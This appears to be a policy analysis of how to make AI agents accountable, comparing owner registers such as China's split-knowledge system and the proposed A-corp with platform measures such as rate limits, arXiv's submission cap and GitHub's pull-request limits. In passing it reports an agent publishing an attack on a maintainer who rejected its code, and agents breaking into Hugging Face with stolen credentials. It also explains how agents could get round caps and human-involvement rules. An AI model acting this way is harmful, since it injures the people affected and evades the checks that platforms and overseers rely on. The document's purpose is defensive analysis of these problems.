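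An open register that listed owners by name would have told Shambaugh in seconds who owned the agent, but it would also have told everyone else who was angry about the attack. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when someone needs it to seek redress. Hadfield and colleagues make a similar suggestion. This arrangement protects careful operators, but the victim has to persuade somebody to release the name.

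Who runs the register affects its accuracy and its dangers. A private company can delete a false entry, but only a government can fine or prosecute the person who made it. But a government that keeps the register may end up with a list of who runs every agent that criticises it. Making registration compulsory gets more agents onto the register, but it also increases this danger.

### China's split register

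In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese national system designed so that no single body can link an agent to its owner. Some of them work for the agencies that operate the system. They wrote before its public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, so they describe its design but report no data on its use.

To link an agent to herself, a person first proves her identity through a Ministry of Public Security service that includes a face check. The ministry then sends the State Information Center, a government data agency, a reference number but not her name. Her agent generates a key pair, and the Center records the public key against the reference number. The Center then issues a credential confirming that a verified person is behind the agent. Whenever a service requests proof, the agent uses the credential to produce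 a new one, and the service keeps a copy.

| Body | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the owner's identity | Which agents she has |
| State Information Center | The reference number and her agents' keys and identifiers | Her identity |
| China Internet Network Information Center | The agent's public address | Any link to a person |
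| Service the agent used | Proofs of which agent called and when | The reference number and her identity |

To trace an agent, a legal authority takes the agent's identifier to the State Information Center to get the reference number, then takes that number to the ministry to get the name. This is what He and colleagues call split-knowledge binding.

The design protects well against companies, thieves and curious officials. A platform doesn't have the owner's name, so it can't sell or leak it, and someone who steals either agency's database gets only half of the link. The design protects much less against the state. Both agencies belong to the same government, and He and colleagues acknowledge that no technical control would stop an authority from improperly demanding both halves. The system does not notify owners when they are traced. Each agency may log its own step, but no overseer can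 currently combine the two logs to check a whole trace.

They also concede that a cryptographic design would resist abuse better if several parties each held part of a key and enough of them had to cooperate to reveal a name. Adopting it would mean rebuilding the national identity service, and the state would probably appoint the parties anyway. They say a country should not use a system like theirs unless its courts can be shown to restrain the tracing authority, but they don't say whether China meets that condition. That is the most important question about the design, because an owner's anonymity from the government depends on the answer.

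A victim can't use the system directly. Shambaugh would have needed an authority willing to start a trace, and GitHub would have needed to require proofs beforehand, since a service that doesn't ask for them keeps no record of them. The trace could also reach the wrong person. The ministry checks each person's identity only once, and that person can then link more agents without another check, so someone paid to lend their name could lend it to many agents.

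### What governments require

He and colleagues report that Chinese law does not require anyone to link an agent to a person through this system, and that the system does not prohibit unlinked agents. Order No. 173, in force since July 2025, governs the ministry's identity service but does not require people to register agents with it. China also has a filing regime for algorithms, which is different from registering each agent that someone starts. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) lists this regime among the duties of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator.

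Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *IDs for AI Systems* points out that they may still not know which AI system it is. The Act also provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, but it lists systems that companies put on the market, so an agent that a hobbyist assembles at home to fix software would not normally appear there.

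In the United States, work on agent identity consists of technical projects at this stage. In 2026, a cybersecurity centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka take the project as a sign that American standards are coming. NIST's guidance is mostly voluntary for private companies. Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. None of these measures would have required MJ Rathbun's operator to register the agent.

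National registers would also have to work across borders. Some researchers argue that a country with strong legal safeguards should refuse a tracing request from a country without them unless the request meets its own standards. This would protect a dissident whose agent has offended a foreign government, but it could also prevent a victim from getting an operator's name even when they know which country's register holds it.

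### What counts as one agent

Every register needs a rule for what gets its own entry. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how difficult it is to write one for AI agents, using a story set in 2030. A man lets Claude improve his home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on a GPT model, and sends out cheap Qwen agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

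*IDs for AI Systems* defines an instance so narrowly that even regenerating a chatbot's answer creates a new one. A register of instances would need dozens of entries for this one job, mostly for agents that existed for minutes. A register of products would need only a few, but the entry for Claude would cover every customer's agents. The Chinese system registers keys, and helpers can share their parent's key. A trace therefore leads to the owner, which is enough to find the operator, but it can't show which helper made the mistake.

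Incidents are also hard to attribute to an agent when its operator can copy it or change its model. MJ Rathbun became a new agent each time its operator switched models if identity depends on the model, but it stayed the same agent if identity depends on the memory and personality file, even though someone or something had also been editing that file. Under either rule, an operator could copy an agent with a bad record and register the copy as new. A register could prevent this by linking incidents to the responsible person, and a sealed register could do so without publishing the person's name.

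Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. They want thick identity so that the law can penalise the AI itself, because owners can't foresee or watch everything an agent decides. They note that the law already punishes employees as well as employers. They argue that a penalty deters only if it falls on the unit that has the goals. They compare penalising the wrong unit to always blaming one identical twin for what the other does, which won't deter the guilty twin if she doesn't care about her sister.

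Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold money, make contracts and be sued. A public register would list its owners, its keys and the limits on what each of its agents may do, such as a $10,000 spending limit. Outsiders wouldn't need to count the AIs inside it, just as customers don't need to count a shop's staff. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because a bad choice would cost the company money. A-corps that kept choosing badly would run out of money and disappear.

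The A-corp gets around the counting problem for contracts, because the other party can refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't present the A-corp's digital certificate. It works less well for attacks. Legally, an action counts as an A-corp's only if it was approved with the A-corp's certificate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials would have had no reason to present one, so investigators would still have had to trace them some other way. An A-corp with $50 in its account also has little to lose, and its victims couldn't collect much unless they could show that the owner should have prevented the harm.

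The prediction that A-corps would come to have coherent goals relies on an analogy with human firms. Arbel and colleagues offer a simulation in which language models adjust to legal penalties. This is some evidence that penalties can influence an AI's choices, but not that AI-run companies would organise themselves as predicted. Arbel and colleagues are also unclear about whether the register of who is behind each A-corp would be public. They write that A-corps "publicly tie AI actions to known humans", but elsewhere compare them to payment cards, where a shop doesn't ordinarily learn who the customer is.

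### Would only honest operators register?

The obvious objection to all these schemes is that people who intend harm won't register, or will register under a borrowed name. Meunier and Major accept this for Web Bot Auth, which they designed for "honest clients that want to be recognised". Arbel and colleagues doubt that demand from customers and trading partners would be enough to make such people register honestly. People harassed by an agent never chose to deal with it, and some platforms would prefer not to know who their visitors are.

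Platforms could make it inconvenient for agents to stay unregistered. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that services handling payments could admit agents without an ID but slow them down. Arbel et al. would go further and legally require businesses to check agents' credentials. Businesses that didn't would share the liability. He et al. expect that even a voluntary system would create pressure to register, and that this pressure would grow as more services demanded proof.

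This reply is convincing where a platform knows it is dealing with an agent. A bank could offer agents a separate connection and accept only registered ones there. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls this an agent channel. On an ordinary website, though, an unregistered agent can pose as a person, and the site has to guess which visitors are agents. Suppose a site gets a million visits a day and these agents make 1% of them. A detector that catches 90% of the agents' visits and wrongly flags 2% of human ones would flag 9,000 visits by agents and 19,800 by people. If the site refused every flagged visit, more than two-thirds of the refused visits would be human. Briefly delaying flagged visits instead would bother people much less, but it would hardly hinder an agent that needs to publish only one post.

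The site could avoid guessing which visitors are agents by requiring every visitor to prove that they are either a person or a registered agent. This would put the burden of identifying agents on human visitors too, including those without identity documents.

Honest operators also need a reason to register. Under Web Bot Auth, websites can treat signed requests however they like. Amazon could use a signature to block the Assistant reliably, while an agent that imitated Chrome might get through. Perplexity refused to identify the Assistant even when doing so didn't require a signature, and it would have more reason to refuse if the label became more reliable and nothing else changed. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests letting agents with an ID skip the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and an agent channel could offer faster access. These rewards would appeal most to businesses that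 depend on regular access, and would offer almost nothing to someone who wants to harass a stranger once.

*IDs for AI Systems* cites an encouraging precedent, HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic and confirms a site's address. HTTPS became the norm without a central body enforcing it because browsers, search engines and other organisations promoted it. But it spread partly because websites could adopt it without publicly naming their owners, and fraudulent sites adopted it too. Agent signatures could spread in the same way and leave an agent's operator just as hard to find.

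Registration would help most with careless operators, who have less reason to avoid it. If a badly configured agent overloaded a company's servers, for example, the register's staff could forward the company's complaint to the agent's owner without revealing the owner's name. MJ Rathbun's operator might have registered if GitHub had required it for submitting code, since the agent's job was to get code accepted. A register would have done little about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they used other people's credentials.

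## Rate limits and other restrictions set by platforms

A platform can restrict what an account does without knowing who or what is behind it. The simplest restriction is a rate limit, a cap on how many actions an account, address or person may take in a given time. A rate limit can remove much of an agent's speed advantage, but it doesn't reveal who operates the agent.

### How a token bucket works

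Many services enforce rate limits with a rule called a token bucket. Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds at most b tokens and starts full. Every action uses one token, and the platform refuses the action if the bucket is empty. New tokens arrive at a steady rate r until the bucket is full again. In a period of length t, the account can therefore take at most

b + rt

actions, which is the tokens it starts with plus those that arrive.

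Suppose a code host gives each account a bucket of 5 tokens and adds one every two hours. An account can then take at most 5 + 0.5 × 24 = 17 actions in a day. A developer who proposes changes to three projects by hand in an evening would never notice the limit. If her agent tried to propose forty changes, it could send five at once but would need 70 hours to send them all. That gives a maintainer time to complain and the developer time to switch the agent off.

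### What another account costs

The rule applies to each account separately, so an operator with N accounts can take up to N(b + rt) actions. With 60 accounts, the daily maximum would rise from 17 to 1,020. The rule therefore restricts operators less when new accounts are cheap.

New accounts are usually cheap. Many platforms ask new users to verify a phone number, and sellers offer these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index that tracks their prices on more than 500 platforms. According to bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*, a verification costs an average of 8 US cents for Facebook, 10 for X and 12 for Amazon. Moltbook, the social network for agents, seems to have had even weaker barriers. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* reports that security researcher Gal Nagli said he had registered 500,000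 accounts there with one agent.

Estimates of what a group of accounts costs can also be too high, because one phone number can often verify several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out the difference. If a number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account has other costs c, then g accounts cost

K · ⌈g/m⌉ + g · c

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. They apply this to published prices for Google accounts from 2013–14, when a single-use verification code cost 14 cents and a SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents. They assume that each card could verify five accounts. Sixty accounts would then cost $8.74 with separate codes, but only $2.02 to $5.38 with shared cards.

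Google could have removed that saving by allowing fewer accounts per number. At the higher card price, a limit of three would have been enough, and it would not have affected anyone who wanted only one account. But even then the operator would have paid only $8.74 for accounts that could take 1,020 actions a day under the example limit.

### Addresses, accounts and people

A platform can also apply the limit to network addresses or to verified people.

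| What the limit applies to | What an operator needs for a second allowance | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Another address, for example from a rented server | Colleagues, students or neighbours who share an address |
| Account | Another email address and often a phone verification | People and useful agents with a lot to post |
| Verified person | Someone else's credential, bought or borrowed | People who can't get verified, and anyone running several useful agents |

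Small changes to a limit per address can have large effects. Tor is a network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through relays, which are computers run by volunteers. In 2023, it raised its limit from two relays per address to eight. Maleki and colleagues calculate that this reduced the number of addresses needed to control a quarter of the relays that serve as directories for hidden websites from 469 to 118. In their model, the change cuts the cost of such an attack by between 8% and 72%, depending on how expensive an address is compared with running a relay. They don't claim that anyone exploited the change.

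A limit per person is the hardest to evade. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends binding all of a person's agents to one credential, so that others can tell they belong to the same person. A personhood credential would do this without revealing the person's name, but many people would have to enrol before a platform could rely on it. A platform can introduce a limit per account or address immediately.

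### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a site where researchers share papers, usually before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit to how fast people could produce papers, and volunteer moderators dealt with submitters who far exceeded it. AI tools have made that limit much less clear. Submissions roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September and generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

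In October, submissions rose again to a record 42,152, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap therefore didn't reduce the total in its first month, but it may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Doubling in two years works out at about 3% a month, so October's rise was slightly faster than average, but one month is too short to establish a change in the trend.

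The total can also rise even if the cap works. If 100 people each submit two papers instead of five, arXiv receives 300 fewer papers, but 300 newcomers with one paper each would offset that. Some authors can also avoid the cap. The academic blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the submitter, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. To judge the cap, arXiv would need to compare how many papers came from frequent submitters before and after it, check whether their co-authors submitted the rest, and see whether the moderators' workload fell.

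Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science entering the record to how much time volunteers have. She argues that a researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days, and that the work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. The cap, which also counts rejected submissions, is probably hardest on prolific researchers who work alone, since they have no co-authors to submit for them. Her argument is strong against a permanent cap but weaker against a temporary one, because without enough moderators, good papers would also wait longer.

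### Requiring a human who understands the change

Open-source projects more often restrict how people use AI than how much they submit. Matplotlib's requirement for a human who understands the code is a common type of rule. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined 281 AI policies, mostly from popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. About two-thirds require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the change, and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable. The policies include 26 bans on fully autonomous agents.

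These rules are difficult to enforce because a maintainer can't see whether a person has understood the code. Asking questions about it used to be a reasonable test, but an agent can now answer them too. The project behind the testing tool Vitest labels requests that seem to have no human involvement and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. This takes its maintainers little effort, but an agent could write the response. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, includes an instruction for autonomous agents to update their memory so that they leave the project alone. This works only if the agent reads and obeys the policy.

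Even when maintainers can't check whether contributors follow a rule, it can save them work by letting them close a request without arguing about the code. A contributor who has accepted responsibility also can't easily blame the model. Closing requests quickly was the most common countermeasure Hora and colleagues found, accounting for 91 of the 188 they counted. But they studied the content of the policies, not how well the policies work. Enforcing such a rule can also provoke an agent, as Shambaugh discovered.

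### GitHub's cap on open pull requests

In February 2026, GitHub let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators (GitHub, 2026). In June, it let projects limit how many pull requests an outside contributor can have open at once. Projects can exempt trusted contributors, and drafts don't count. Pull requests that a contributor's AI agent opens count towards that contributor's limit. In August, GitHub let organisations set one limit for all their projects, according to its *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

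The cap on open requests limits the length of the queue more than the rate of new requests. If a project allows each account three open requests and takes six days to deal with each, an account can submit one every two days on average. If maintainers close bad requests within minutes, the agent can open another immediately. It could also close its own requests and replace them. A maintainer might therefore still have to look at dozens of requests in a day.

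The evidence that the cap helps is anecdotal. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes maintainers at three projects who welcome it but gives no before-and-after figures. One of them, at Homebrew, a tool for installing software, says the cap keeps contributions at a level the project can handle. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that, across the site, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September, up from 17% in March. Those figures don't show that the cap failed, because each project chooses whether to use it and many agent-written requests are welcome.

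GitHub acknowledges that its cap on open pull requests in each project doesn't stop someone from opening them across hundreds of projects. An agent could have one pull request open in each of 300 projects without reaching any project's limit. MJ Rathbun, an agent that offered code to several projects, worked in a similar way on a smaller scale. A single project can't easily stop this because it would have to monitor the others. GitHub can see all the requests, and says it is exploring controls that work across projects.

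### Labels and selective checks on Reddit

Reddit focuses on accounts that behave like software. PPC Land (2026) reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the policy on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Developers can register permitted automated accounts, which then carry an "[App]" label, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*.

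Reddit asks accounts to prove that a human is present only if they show signs of automation. Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026) gives unusually fast posting as an example. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that a user can respond with a passkey or Face ID, and that Reddit may restrict an account that fails. Most people avoid the check, but so does an agent that posts slowly. Face ID shows only that someone unlocked a device, which an operator could presumably do for several agents.

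Reddit was removing about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day when it announced the policy. That number shows how easily people can create accounts, but it doesn't measure the effect of the new checks.

### Fees, deposits and approval queues

A fee applies to every action, so an operator can't avoid it by using more accounts. At 5 cents a post, 1,020 posts would cost $51, while someone who posted three times would pay 15 cents. It is hard to set a price that deters abuse without driving away ordinary users. Maleki and colleagues cite an earlier study of a similar idea for email, which would make a sender's computer do a demanding calculation before sending each message. The study concluded that this wouldn't stop spam, because spammers could use hijacked computers and a calculation demanding enough to deter them would also burden legitimate senders. A fee might help more with attribution,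 since a payment leaves a record.

A refundable deposit costs honest users less than spammers. Suppose a platform takes a $5 deposit with each post and keeps it if moderators find that the post breaks the rules. If the platform wrongly keeps 2% of honest users' deposits and correctly keeps 80% of spammers', a post costs an honest user 10 cents on average and a spammer $4. But moderators have to review the posts, and some people can't spare $5 even temporarily.

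An approval queue holds an action until somebody allows it. GitHub (2021) introduced one for first-time contributors, whose code can't trigger a project's automated checks until a collaborator approves. The website builder Docusaurus requires approval before anyone submits a significant change. The Decoder reports that arXiv uses prior peer review elsewhere as a filter for computer science review articles and position papers.

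Unlike a rate limit, a review queue can stop harmful content before anyone but the reviewer sees it. But reviewing forty pull requests at ten minutes each would take a maintainer nearly seven hours. A queue for code would also have left MJ Rathbun's blog unchecked, and GitHub could hardly review every blog post it hosts.

### A separate channel for declared agents

A separate channel for agents, perhaps one that accepts only signed requests, would let a platform set limits designed for software. During an incident, the platform could pause that channel without locking out human users.

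The size of the limits would affect whether operators declared their agents. If an ordinary account can take 17 actions a day and a declared agent only 10, an operator does better by having the agent pose as a person. If the declared agent can take 100, declaring it becomes worthwhile. A welcoming policy may also encourage disclosure. The OpenClaw project accepts AI-written pull requests as "first-class citizens" and asks contributors to disclose them.

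### Whom these limits stop

Rate limits work best against operators who aren't trying to evade them. For example, a company could use one to slow a misconfigured agent that was overloading its servers. The agent's owner, unaware of the problem, would be unlikely to buy extra accounts to get around the limit. The company could impose the limit without help from a model vendor or a register, and without identifying anyone who had a good reason to stay anonymous.

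The same limit can slow a useful agent that compares thousands of prices for a customer, or a person who has a lot to contribute. Exemptions help people with an established record. GitHub plans to let contributors pass a limit automatically based on signals such as an earlier accepted request or the age of their account. Newcomers would still face the limit, and old accounts would become more valuable to buyers.

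No rate limit would have prevented the attack on Shambaugh, because the attack took only one post and any rate limit allows at least one. A stricter limit might have kept MJ Rathbun from offering code to so many projects, but the agent had offered matplotlib only one change before the attack.

Evading a limit can leave evidence. In the Google data that Maleki and colleagues use, 58% of abusive accounts belonged to clusters of five or more accounts that shared a phone number. A platform that finds one harmful agent can look for others with the same number, although families and small businesses share numbers too. If the operator bought the SIM card anonymously, the platform could link the accounts to one another without learning who was behind them.
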